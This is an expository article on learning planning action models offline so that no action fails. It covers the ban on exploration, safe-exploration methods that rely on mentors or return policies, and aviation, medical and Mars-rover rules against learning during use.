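# Guaranteeing success for systems that must learn offline and cannot afford a failed action

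## Plans, recorded runs and the ways an action can fail

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from the present situation to a desired one. A planning program normally starts from a description of what each available action requires and what it changes. If nobody has written that description, the system has to learn it. Many systems learn by trying actions and correcting themselves after each failure. Others have to learn beforehand from recordings of what people or other agents did, and then act correctly the first time, because a failed action would have serious consequences or because they couldn't make a new plan afterwards. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) defines learning under these conditions as a precise mathematical problem. A toy delivery domain is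 enough to define the terms this problem uses.

### One truck, one package, three locations

In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) use an example domain with a truck, a package and three locations, A, B and C, much as Stern and Juba did before them. The truck can move between any two locations, load the package and unload it.

Seven possible facts cover everything that matters here: the truck is at A, at B or at C, and the package is at A, at B, at C or on the truck. A *literal* is one such fact or its negation, such as "the truck is at A" or "the truck is not at A". A *state* specifies which of the seven facts are true at one moment. Seven yes-or-no facts allow 128 combinations, but only 12 can occur, because the truck has three possible places and the package has four. The others are impossible, such as those with the truck in two places or the package nowhere.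 Nau (2025) points out in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, that these combinations do no harm, because no plan leads to one if the start state and the actions make sense.

Each *action* has preconditions and effects. A *precondition* is a literal that must hold before the agent can carry the action out, and an *effect* is a literal that the action makes true. For the truck they look like this:

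| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move from X to Y | truck at X | truck at Y; truck not at X |
| Load at X | truck at X; package at X | package on truck; package not at X |
| Unload at X | truck at X; package on truck | package at X; package not on truck |

Together the rows make up the *action model* of the domain. Whatever the effects leave out stays as it was. In symbols, if the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is

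$$a(s) = \mathit{eff}(a) \cup \{\, l \in s : \neg l \notin \mathit{eff}(a) \,\}$$

which means the effects, plus every literal of the old state that the effects do not contradict. This saves an enormous amount of writing. With ten packages instead of one, the domain has $3 \times 4^{10}$ states, more than three million, and three rows still describe all of it. The letters X and Y stand for any location. Planning researchers call a row with such placeholders *lifted*, and a specific action like "load at B" *grounded*. Three lifted actions give 12 grounded ones here (six moves, three loads, three unloads).

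A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent settles before carrying out the first. Suppose the truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to have the package at C. Four actions do it:

| Truck | Package | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | move from A to B |
| B | B | load at B |
| B | on truck | move from B to C |
| C | on truck | unload at C |
| C | C | (goal reached) |

The same table, read row by row, is also a *trajectory*, which is a recording of one run, alternating between states and actions from the first state to the last. A *transition* is one step of the trajectory (the state before, the action, and the state after). The *demonstrator* is the person or program that drove the truck.

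An action can fail in two ways. In the simpler case, a precondition does not hold. For example, the agent tries to load a package at B, where the truck is, but the package is at C. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) states the usual convention that such an action is inapplicable and its result undefined. A real truck would do something, perhaps close its arm on empty air, but the model does not specify what.

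In the other case, the action runs but its result is not the one the agent expected. Suppose a modeller who has only watched deliveries to C writes down that unloading puts the package at C, wherever the truck is. The truck and the package are both at A, and the package should go to C. According to this model, the agent only needs to load the package at A and unload it there. Both actions run, and the package ends up back on the ground at A. This kind of failure is worse because execution doesn't stop. If the plan had continued with driving to C and loading the package there, the first visible sign of trouble would have been the failed load at C, two steps after the unloading at A.

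Classical planning, the oldest and simplest form of planning, assumes that only one agent acts, that nothing else changes the world, that each action has a single certain result and that the agent sees the whole state. Under those assumptions, both kinds of failure can come only from a wrong action model. Without them, there are many other causes, and Nau lists a gripper that slips on a doorknob, a locked door, and a bystander who puts something on the robot halfway through. He considers such errors usually tolerable if they are rare and their consequences are not severe, but the second condition does not hold for a system that cannot tolerate a failed action.

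### Where action models come from

Planning programs, or planners, read the action model in a formal language. Fikes and Nilsson introduced the classic one, STRIPS, in 1971. The most widely used today is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which McDermott and colleagues published in 1998. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) describes its two files. The domain file contains the types of fact and the actions, and the problem file contains the objects, the start state and the goal. Tomorrow's delivery needs a new problem file but can use the same domain file. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) explains that in the STRIPS part of PDDL, preconditions and effects are lists joined by "and". This part of the language does not allow "or", or effects that depend on circumstances.

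From the start state, a planner can list the actions whose preconditions hold, compute the state each would produce, and repeat until some state satisfies the goal. The number of states grows very quickly, so good planners guide the search with an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, describe a common way to get this estimate, which is to pretend that actions never make a fact false. A truck that has driven from A to B then counts as being in both places. This makes the problem much easier, and the length of its solution serves as the estimate. The search uses only the model and never tests an action on a real truck, so the plan is only as reliable as the model.

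Writing that model by hand is, in Stern and Juba's words, "notoriously hard", and Tantakoun and colleagues call the reliance on specialised expertise a major bottleneck. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic State-Transition Systems*, do list relative ease of building among the attractions of classical models, but presumably they are comparing them with richer models, which must also include probabilities or durations. The difficulty, which a three-row table doesn't show, is in leaving nothing out. In Nau's example of drilling a hole in a piece of metal, the modeller has to consider whether this machine with this bit can make this hole, whether the bit is installed, and whether someone has clamped the workpiece to the table. The planner will produce plans that fail if the modeller forgets a precondition, and will miss plans that would have worked if the modeller adds an unnecessary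 one.

Large language models now write first drafts of such descriptions from ordinary text, and Tantakoun and colleagues surveyed about 80 papers on this work. They warn that current methods generate only one version of the domain, which may not capture all the necessary constraints. This is the worst defect for a system that must avoid failed actions, because a missing constraint is what makes an action fail.

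The other route is to learn the model from data. *Offline learning* uses only data recorded before the system acts. *Online learning* uses the results of the system's own actions while it is in use. For example, if the truck tries to load and fails, the learner corrects its model and the planner makes a new plan from wherever the truck now is (*replanning*). IRALe, one of the online methods that Chen and colleagues survey, explores actions in states where the preconditions it has learned so far almost hold. This is a sensible way to find out quickly which preconditions are real, but it risks failed actions.

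A model learned offline is not necessarily trustworthy. Stern and Juba note that ARMS and LOCM, two well-known programs that learn from recorded plans, produce approximate models, with no guarantee that plans made using those models will work. Research on learning from recordings continues, and *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions* (2026) deals with recordings that contain very little information.

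A system can also follow a *policy* instead of a plan. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from the current state. For deliveries to C, a short policy is enough. If the package is at C, the truck stops. If the package is on board, the truck unloads it when at C and otherwise moves to C. If the package is anywhere else, the truck loads it when they are in the same place and otherwise moves to it. This policy covers all 12 states. If the package slides off at B just before the truck leaves, a truck following a fixed plan drives to C and fails to unload, while one following the policy loads the package again. But a policy requires the agent to observe the state at every step, and it must be right in every state the agent might reach, including states that no recording contains. If the model is correct and every action has a certain result, a plan works just as well.

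### What ε and δ measure

No finite number of recordings guarantees full knowledge of a domain, because the effects of an action that never appears in them may stay unknown. Guarantees about learning therefore usually take a statistical form called "probably approximately correct", which goes back to work by Leslie Valiant in 1984. The user chooses the largest acceptable error rate on future cases, ε (epsilon), and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ (delta). The guarantee is that the error rate will be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

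Suppose the package is waiting at C in 5% of delivery jobs, and the learner can handle those jobs only if at least one recording shows a truck loading at C. A randomly chosen recording lacks that scene with probability 0.95, so $m$ independent recordings all lack it with probability $0.95^m$. This is about 60% for ten recordings and 4.8% for 59, so 59 recordings are enough to bring δ below 5% for this one situation, with ε also at 5%. Here ε is a share of future jobs, whereas δ is the chance of having collected an unrepresentative set of recordings. A situation that occurs in fewer than 5% of jobs may well be absent from the recordings, but then the learner fails on fewer than 5% of jobs because of it.

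A real domain contains many such situations, and the learner has to get nearly all of the common ones right at once, so the number goes up. For their simple truck domain, with ε and δ both at 5%, Juba and colleagues calculate that 324 trajectories suffice. Their count leaves out the facts about which location the package is at; with those included, the same formula gives 412. Both figures assume that future jobs come from the same source as the recordings, so neither applies if the depot starts taking a different kind of order.

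In most uses of the framework, an error is a wrong answer. Stern and Juba instead count an error when the learner finds no plan for a solvable problem, which is a milder failure.

### The problem of 2017

Their *safe model-free planning problem* runs as follows. The learner receives the variables that describe a state, a start state, a goal, and a set of trajectories from successful runs in the same domain. It does not receive the action model. It must return a plan that reaches the goal under the real action model, which it never sees. ("Model-free" means here that nobody supplies a model. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, the word usually describes methods that never build one, but Stern and Juba's method does build one.)

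The recordings may start from other states and end at other goals. They show every state in full and contain no failed attempts. Stern and Juba suggest collecting them by monitoring the agent while a human operator controls it.

A learner could avoid every failure by never returning a plan, so Stern and Juba add a statistical requirement called *approximate completeness*. Given a new solvable problem from the same source as the recordings, the learner must return a working plan, except that it may report finding none with probability at most ε. The parameter δ bounds the probability that the recordings are too unrepresentative for the learner to meet this requirement. Neither ε nor δ allows the learner to return a plan that fails during execution.

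Even the truck example shows how demanding this is. Suppose the only recording is the run in the table above, and the new job starts with the truck at C and the package at A, with B as the destination. Anyone who knows trucks would plan to move to A, load, move to B and unload. The recording contains only one of those four grounded actions, the move from A to B, and the truck was empty when it made that move. Now it would be carrying the package. The recording doesn't rule out the possibility that the road from A to B cannot bear a loaded truck, and the learner is not allowed to send the truck down the road to find out.

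## Why trial and error is ruled out

By refusing to send the loaded truck down an untried road, the learner gives up the most obvious way of finding out about the road. Stern and Juba justify this in two sentences. Spelled out, their argument has three premises:

1. No action may fail.
2. An action may fail if the agent does not know its preconditions and effects.
3. Exploring means taking actions whose preconditions or effects the agent does not know.

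Therefore the agent may not explore, and everything it learns about its actions must come from runs that somebody else carried out.

Premise 1 has to be stricter than it seems, because "may" expresses a prohibition there and a possibility in premise 2. It must forbid every action that could fail as far as the agent knows, however unlikely the failure. Someone who can tolerate one failed load in a thousand can allow some exploration, and only has to decide how much. Premise 3 is close to a definition. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) explains that a learner has to select inputs with unpredictable consequences to learn about them. If the agent could already predict the result, it would normally have nothing to gain by trying.

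*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result here, because the agent gets its first evidence only after making an irreversible choice. A guarantee is possible only if every error is recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or it can get outside help. Each of the main objections to the ban on exploration relies on at least one of these conditions.

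Exploration is also hard to keep small if the agent is ambitious enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to act optimally in the long run in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep retrying everything, because after any finite number of attempts, one more might still bring maximum reward forever. If each dangerous attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $p$, it survives $n$ attempts with probability at most $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 1%, this is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500. Assuming the real environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will almost surely either be destroyed or lose every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitation. A delivery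 truck doesn't need such a strong guarantee, so the theorem doesn't rule out every cautious experiment, but it does show that "explore until you are sure" is a bad rule where something can break for good.

### Costly failure and impossible replanning

Juba and colleagues name two situations that call for plans that cannot fail: failure is too costly, *or* the agent has too little computing power to replan. Stern and Juba's illustration is a team of nanobots inside a human body that find a medical target and deliver a drug to it. The example is hypothetical. They cite a 2007 article on the architecture of such robots and describe no actual deployment. It also combines both conditions, since the nanobots probably couldn't replan and the patient would stay ill if the plan failed. To see whether either condition would be enough alone, we have to separate them:

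| | The agent can replan | The agent cannot replan |
|---|---|---|
| A failed action is tolerable | Trial and error during use: the truck fails to load, corrects its model and makes a new plan | Trial and error between runs: this run is lost, but somebody resets the system and improves the next plan |
| A failed action is unacceptable | No exploration; replanning helps only after disturbances from outside | No exploration, and the first plan has to work to the end (the nanobots) |

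If a failed action is unacceptable, that alone rules out trial and error. Replanning does not help an agent when it explores, because the damage is done before it can make a new plan. Replanning is still useful when something goes wrong for reasons other than an error in the model, such as a package sliding off the truck.

The impossibility of replanning does not by itself rule out trial and error. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach. No new plan can help, because the arm cannot bring the object back. But a human supervisor can put it back, and the arm can try again with a little more experience. Trial and error works here, though each failure loses a run and takes some of the supervisor's time. It is ruled out only when losing a run is itself unacceptable, which is the first condition.

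Being unable to replan makes small failures more serious, but it isn't enough on its own to justify banning exploration. A nanobot that fails to open its drug container does no direct harm, but if it can't make another plan, the patient doesn't get the drug. Stern and Juba probably had this in mind. In some fields, the designer can't weigh these consequences because a regulator or the rules of a mission forbid learning during use.

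### Ways round the ban

The simplest suggestion is to let the agent fail in a simulator, where its failures do no damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) recommends doing as much exploration as possible in simulation, but says that some real exploration will probably always be necessary because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. *Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses a self-driving car that learns to avoid pedestrians in simulation, and concludes that some risk of extremely harmful actions remains after deployment, however good the training was.

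A more basic problem for action models is that whoever programs the simulator has to decide what happens when a loaded truck drives from A to B. If the programmer knows, the simulator passes existing knowledge on to the learner, which can be very useful because preconditions are hard to read off a large physics program. If the programmer doesn't know and assumes that every road bears every load, the learner can practise on the simulated road a thousand times and will learn only what the programmer assumed.

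Another suggestion is to explore only where the agent can get back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from the way people learn to fly a model helicopter. Beginners stay so low that they can switch off the engine at any moment and still land safely. Most exploration algorithms lack this caution because their designers assume that any state can be reached from any other, so that every mistake can eventually be put right. A crashed helicopter can't put anything right. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow an exploration policy $\pi_o$ only if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ with

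$$E_\beta\, E_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\Pr(\text{reaching } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state, $S_T$ is the state in which the recall order reaches the agent, and $\beta$ is the agent's belief about how the world works. In this formula, δ is a required chance of success, but in Stern and Juba's learning guarantees it is an allowed chance of failure.

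The return policy has to work across the whole belief. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way home from a certain place is the upper path on one and the lower path on the other. Going there without knowing which path is right would be reckless, even though a way home certainly exists. The formula rules this out for any δ above one half, provided that the wrong path is a dead end and nothing on the way reveals the right one.

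This method needs a prior belief that assigns a probability to every way the actions might behave. If the belief is badly wrong, so is the calculated chance of return. The method also needs a tolerance for failure, because Moldovan and Abbeel consider certain return too strict a requirement for most environments, where some very unlucky sequence of events can always break the system. A system can also meet the method's safety condition and still do irreversible harm before it returns, as when a nanobot releases its drug into the wrong tissue.

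*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) replaces the belief about the actions with an assumption about the terrain. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, guides a simulated rover over real elevation data. Each place has an unknown safety value that must not fall below a threshold, and the algorithm assumes that this value changes by no more than a fixed amount per metre. Suppose the threshold is 4, the maximum change is 2 per metre, and the rover measures a value of 10 where it stands. Ignoring measurement error, everywhere within three metres must be safe, since $10 - 2 \times 3 = 4$. The rover may move to a place only if the place passes this test and the rover can both reach it and return safely. It then measures again, which expands the region known to be safe.

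This is a real exception to premise 3. Moving to a place that the rover has already shown to be safe can still provide new information, because a measurement there also gives information about neighbouring places. The truck domain has no such neighbours because its facts are either true or false. An engineer could measure how far a bridge sags under the empty truck and calculate whether it would bear a full one, but somebody would have to supply the engineering knowledge. SafeMDP also needs a lot of knowledge: a safe starting area, a limit on how fast safety changes, and the exact destination of every move. A learner of action models doesn't have the last of these. Turchetta and colleagues call safety without any prior knowledge of the safety values "an impossible task", and even with this knowledge their guarantee holds only with high probability.

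The agent could also ask a mentor before it takes a risky action, as in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). At each step the agent has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is its chance of surviving the whole run. At 0.999 per step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 37%. Most learning theory only requires the average error per step to approach zero, which is far too weak here.

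To benefit from an answer more than once, the agent has to apply it to similar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume

$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi(x)$ is what the mentor would do in situation $x$, and $L$ is a constant. In other words, advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Even with this assumption, they prove that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking throughout its life or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. The result becomes positive if the mentor's behaviour also belongs to a class of rules that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn by ordinary means. The additional risk compared with the mentor, and the share of steps at which the agent asks, then both approach zero as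 the run gets longer. A bridge that carries nine tonnes and collapses at ten fits this scheme badly, because there a small difference between situations has an enormous effect.

In the later paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to an agent that also has to earn rewards. Their bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million ($2^{22}$) times as many steps. This is a worst-case bound, and real tasks may be much easier.

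Stern and Juba's argument rules out exploration but not asking for help, since an agent that asks still learns from what somebody else would do. Such an agent doesn't need to learn everything beforehand. DAgger, a method for imitating experts, similarly consults the expert about situations the learner has got into. Under Stern and Juba's method, a person could drive the truck when the planner finds no plan, and add the run to the recordings. Purely offline learning therefore requires a further premise, that nobody can answer while the system is in use, which is plausible for a nanobot but much less so for a truck with a radio.

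Finally, the designer could compute *contingency branches*, which are parts of a plan that the agent follows only if it observes a particular outcome, such as "if the package is not on the truck after loading, look for it at C". A large computer can prepare all the branches in advance, so the agent only has to look up the next step. In the extreme case, the branches form a policy covering every state. This approach works well for an agent with limited computing power, as long as it has enough memory and can observe the outcomes.

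Planning a branch for each outcome requires knowing which outcomes are possible, including those of failed actions, and the usual planning models leave the result of an inapplicable action undefined. Branches can make up for an inability to replan, but they don't prevent the first failure or make it any more acceptable.

### The risk to the demonstrators

If exploration is dangerous, banning it may only move the danger from the agent to the people who provide the demonstrations, because somebody had to drive the truck before anyone had a model of it. The nanobots are a difficult case, because recording successful runs inside a body requires somebody to steer such robots through one first.

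Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose the action whenever it would otherwise explore. They call this "outsourcing exploration" and admit that it makes sense only if we can trust the mentor not to cause the failure we are worried about, so a pilot should be the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery. Pilots and surgeons learned from teachers rather than by trying everything, and they can stop and change their minds halfway through. Cohen and colleagues also believe that a mentor may never take some very dangerous sequences of actions, simply because these are complicated and unfamiliar, even if the mentor couldn't recognise them as dangerous. An agent that keeps to what the recordings support will avoid these sequences too, although nobody could have written a rule against them.

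One set of recordings can also serve any number of trucks, whereas a thousand trucks that each explore for themselves take the same risks a thousand times. Stern and Juba's learner needs only successful runs, so nobody has to fail on purpose to train it. These arguments are convincing for work that people already do, but they don't address work that nobody has done before. Somebody has to do that work first, and banning the agent from trial and error only means that it will be somebody else.

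### What a learner gains by failing

Stern and Juba have also worked on the opposite approach. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (2026), which they wrote with Mordoch, Benyamin and others, presents NOAM, a program that starts without any recordings and learns from its own successes and failures. It keeps a safe action model, which permits only actions that are certain to work, and an optimistic one, which also permits many that might not. NOAM first looks for a plan with the safe model, then with the optimistic one. If neither gives a plan that works, it explores, prioritizing actions whose outcome it can't yet predict, until it has made 100 successful steps or 50,000 failed attempts.

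The agent can tolerate fifty thousand failures because Mordoch and colleagues assume that a failed action leaves the state unchanged and that the agent notices the failure. Under these assumptions, premise 1 does not hold.

They tested NOAM on nine planning domains that involve quantities as well as true-or-false facts. After 80 training problems, they used each of the two models to solve 20 new ones, and averaged the results over five such splits. The table gives the percentages for four of the domains:

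| Domain | Safe model: solved | Safe model: planner reported no solution | Safe model: out of time | Optimistic model: solved | Optimistic model: plan could not be carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverlog (deliveries) | 53 | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Rovers | 50 | 46 | 4 | 88 | 0 |
| Satellite | 24 | 15 | 61 | 71 | 2 |
| Pogo (crafting in Minecraft) | 81 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 76 |

In all nine domains, every plan the safe model produced could be carried out. It solved fewer problems than the optimistic model in four domains, the same number in one and more in the other four. Some of its losses come from slow planning rather than missing knowledge. In Driverlog the planner ran out of time on every problem it failed to solve, perhaps because cautious preconditions are long and complicated. A faster planner might recover much of the 47% loss there, so the 46% loss in Rovers is a better measure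 of how much caution reduces the number of problems solved.

In another Minecraft domain, crafting adds four sticks to the agent's inventory, but during training the agent only crafted sticks when it had none. Both models therefore contained the effect "the number of sticks becomes four". The safe model also required the number to be zero beforehand, so its prediction was always right. The optimistic model had no such requirement, so it predicted the wrong number whenever the agent already had sticks.

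These figures still don't measure the full disadvantage of banning exploration, because NOAM's safe model benefited from risks the agent took during training. A comparison within the same study comes closer. In Rovers, NOAM without its safe model solved 66% of the training problems, compared with 56% for the complete program. In Satellite, the figures were 44% and 40%. Mordoch and colleagues explain that the complete program solved some problems with safe plans and learned nothing new from them, while the other version solved the same problems with risky plans and did learn from them.

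They also prove that when the numerical preconditions are linear inequalities that must all hold, only successful attempts enlarge the set of states in which a safe model can permit an action. If the loaded truck breaks down on the road from A to B, for example, the safe planner still avoids that road, as it did before. This makes the ban look less limiting, because a safe learner misses only the untried actions that would have worked and that the planner could have used from then on.

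## Where learning during use is barred in practice

A delivery company can decide how much caution its trucks need. An aircraft manufacturer has to convince an authority, which wants to know exactly what it is approving, and that is difficult if the system will keep changing afterward. A system on Mars needs no such approval, but a warning from Earth arrives too late to stop a bad move. The resulting restrictions are easy to confuse because some concern what a system may learn and others whether it can change its plan.

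### New plans from an old model

Suppose the truck's action model is *frozen*, meaning that it stays fixed from the day the truck goes into service. The planner can still use the model as often as necessary, for example to make a new plan after the package has slid off. Such replanning changes only the sequence of actions, whereas learning would change the actions' preconditions and effects.

A system that may replan but not learn copes well with accidents but badly with errors in its own model. Suppose a truck's loading arm works only when the engine is off, and the model lacks this precondition. If the truck tries to load with the engine on, the action fails and changes nothing. The planner still has the same state and the same model, so it will normally return the same plan, which fails again. The system could escape this loop by remembering the failed action and avoiding it, but that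 would be learning during use.

Learning is harder to distinguish from other updates in a robot that explores unknown ground. When its cameras detect a rock, the software adds the rock to its description of the state, and the model can stay frozen. But when the wheels slip on sand more than predicted and the software corrects its slip estimate, it changes its prediction of what an action will do. This is a small amount of learning, and a rule that freezes "the model" has to specify whether it is allowed.

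### Aircraft

Aviation has the clearest published limit on learning during use. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, a March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers only offline learning in which the model is "frozen" at the time of approval. It leaves out online learning and reinforcement learning. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, so this isn't formally a ban. But a manufacturer whose system keeps learning in flight has no agreed way to show that the system is safe, which probably has much the same effect in practice.

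In the same paper, EASA expects some frozen systems to replan. At Level 1, the system supports a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, it can select and carry out actions itself, while the person oversees it and can override it at any time. In the more advanced form of Level 2, pilot and system work towards a shared goal. For example, the system might control speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim. EASA expects such a system to be able to "readjust strategies and task allocation in real time", which it can do without changing its trained parameters.

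The model is frozen mainly because an authority needs a fixed object to certify. With conventional aircraft software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that they cannot do this for a trained model, because its behaviour comes from the training process and from numerical weights that no requirements document specifies. The evidence for certification therefore has to come from examining the finished model, and it applies only to that model.

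EASA asks for a lot of this evidence. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists numerical bounds on how well the model generalises, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that its behaviour is stable across the whole *operational design domain*, which is the declared range of conditions it has to work in, rare ones included. A generalisation bound is a guarantee of the ε and δ kind. For rare errors, such a bound is expensive to obtain by testing. To be 95% confident that a model errs in fewer than one case in a million, engineers need about three million independent test cases without a single error, since

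$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{3\,000\,000} \approx 0.05$$

Even then, the test cases may miss the combination of circumstances that matters. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a complete input space, which may be large, and that this has led researchers to look for proofs. One early result came from Reluplex, a program that checks mathematically whether any input in a given range can make a neural network produce a forbidden output. Researchers used it to prove ten behavioural properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Such a proof is valid only for one particular set of weights, so if the network adjusts its weights after a flight, somebody has to prove the properties again before the next one.

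However, freezing a model's weights doesn't always make its behaviour repeatable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* points out that a fixed model can respond differently to identical inputs if it samples its outputs at random, as language models usually do.

EASA also does not yet accept frozen models in the most critical components. Aviation authorities assign each component an assurance level according to how serious its failure would be, and for airborne equipment A is the strictest. Initially, EASA will not accept models trained on labelled examples (*supervised learning*) at level A or B, and will accept models trained on unlabelled data (*unsupervised learning*) only at level D. Models used at the permitted levels must be frozen.

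Several later documents are in preparation. Most of the dates below come from EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the work programme of a European standards committee.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Supervised and unsupervised learning; Levels 1 and 2; frozen models only |
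| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of 10 November 2025 | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft; publication due in December 2026 | Development and certification of aircraft systems with machine learning |
| Study of reinforcement learning for ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft; publication due in June 2027 | What the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning |

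NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards binding rules. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it covers supervised and unsupervised learning and prepares the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02, so the rulemaking started from guidance that covers only frozen models. The rulemaking also applies the European Union's AI Act to aircraft. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. According to EASA's page for the proposal, the new specifications respond to the requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act.

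EASA (2026) presents proposed Issue 03 as completing the range of techniques it had planned to cover, including systems that operate with no human user present. The proposal includes reinforcement learning, but that does not by itself permit an aircraft to learn in flight. A developer can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator, freeze it, and then submit it for approval.

The industry standard has taken longer than its developers hoped. The American standards organisation SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019. In August 2025, their slides still gave June 2026 as the publication target (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft that same month. The target has since moved to December.

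In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays static while it operates, from *learning* AI, which continually adapts. A set of slides about the roadmap (FAA, 2024) makes the distinction one of its guiding principles. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the agency's concern that learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade their performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile". The roadmap does not prohibit learning during operation, but it plainly gives a reason for doing so, which is that the evidence used to approve a system describes it as it was on the day of approval.

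### Medical software

Medical regulators have the same problem with changing software, though often for a more ordinary reason. A program that marks possible fractures on X-rays, for example, could learn from each new image once a doctor has confirmed the diagnosis. It wouldn't need to try anything on a patient, so Stern and Juba's argument against exploration doesn't apply. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one version of the program, and next month's version may be worse. A program that chooses treatments would have to experiment on patients in order to explore, so researchers who want to learn treatment policies for sepsis use hospital records instead.

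The FDA's answer is the *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer submits it together with the application to sell the device. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that it contain:

1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
2. the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
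3. an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. A plan for the X-ray program might include retraining twice a year on images from new types of scanner. The manufacturer might have to test each version on images never used with an earlier version, and release it only if it finds at least as many fractures as the old one with no more false alarms.

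Under this arrangement, the FDA still approves something fixed, but part of it is now a procedure for producing later models. It is important that the procedure is specific, because a promise to "improve the program as data become available" would give the agency nothing to assess. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains which modifications still require a new application.

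Predetermined change control plans are available on all three main routes to the American market, including premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices. The FDA first finalised its guidance on the plans on 4 December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the December text differed little from the earlier draft about which modifications are suitable, though its title now covered AI in general and not only machine learning. Ropes & Gray (2024), in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, considers the plans particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. American medical regulation therefore allows a model to change if there is agreement beforehand on how it may do so.

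### Perseverance and the twenty-minute delay

For a Mars rover, the obstacle is the time radio signals take to travel between Earth and Mars. NASA gives the average distance as 225 million kilometres, which a signal crosses in about twelve and a half minutes. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* puts the distance in December 2025 at 362 million kilometres, or about twenty minutes each way.

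On 10 December the Perseverance rover drove 246 metres in two and a half hours (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026), an average of about 1.6 metres per minute. If a camera image showed a hazard and an operator on Earth reacted instantly, the order to stop would reach the rover forty minutes after it took the picture, when it had driven about another 66 metres. The operators therefore have to send a route in advance and find out afterwards how it went.

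For a Mars rover, the lack of a live link prevents learning during use, and this is serious because a failed action may be impossible to undo. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out, since nobody could go and pull it free.

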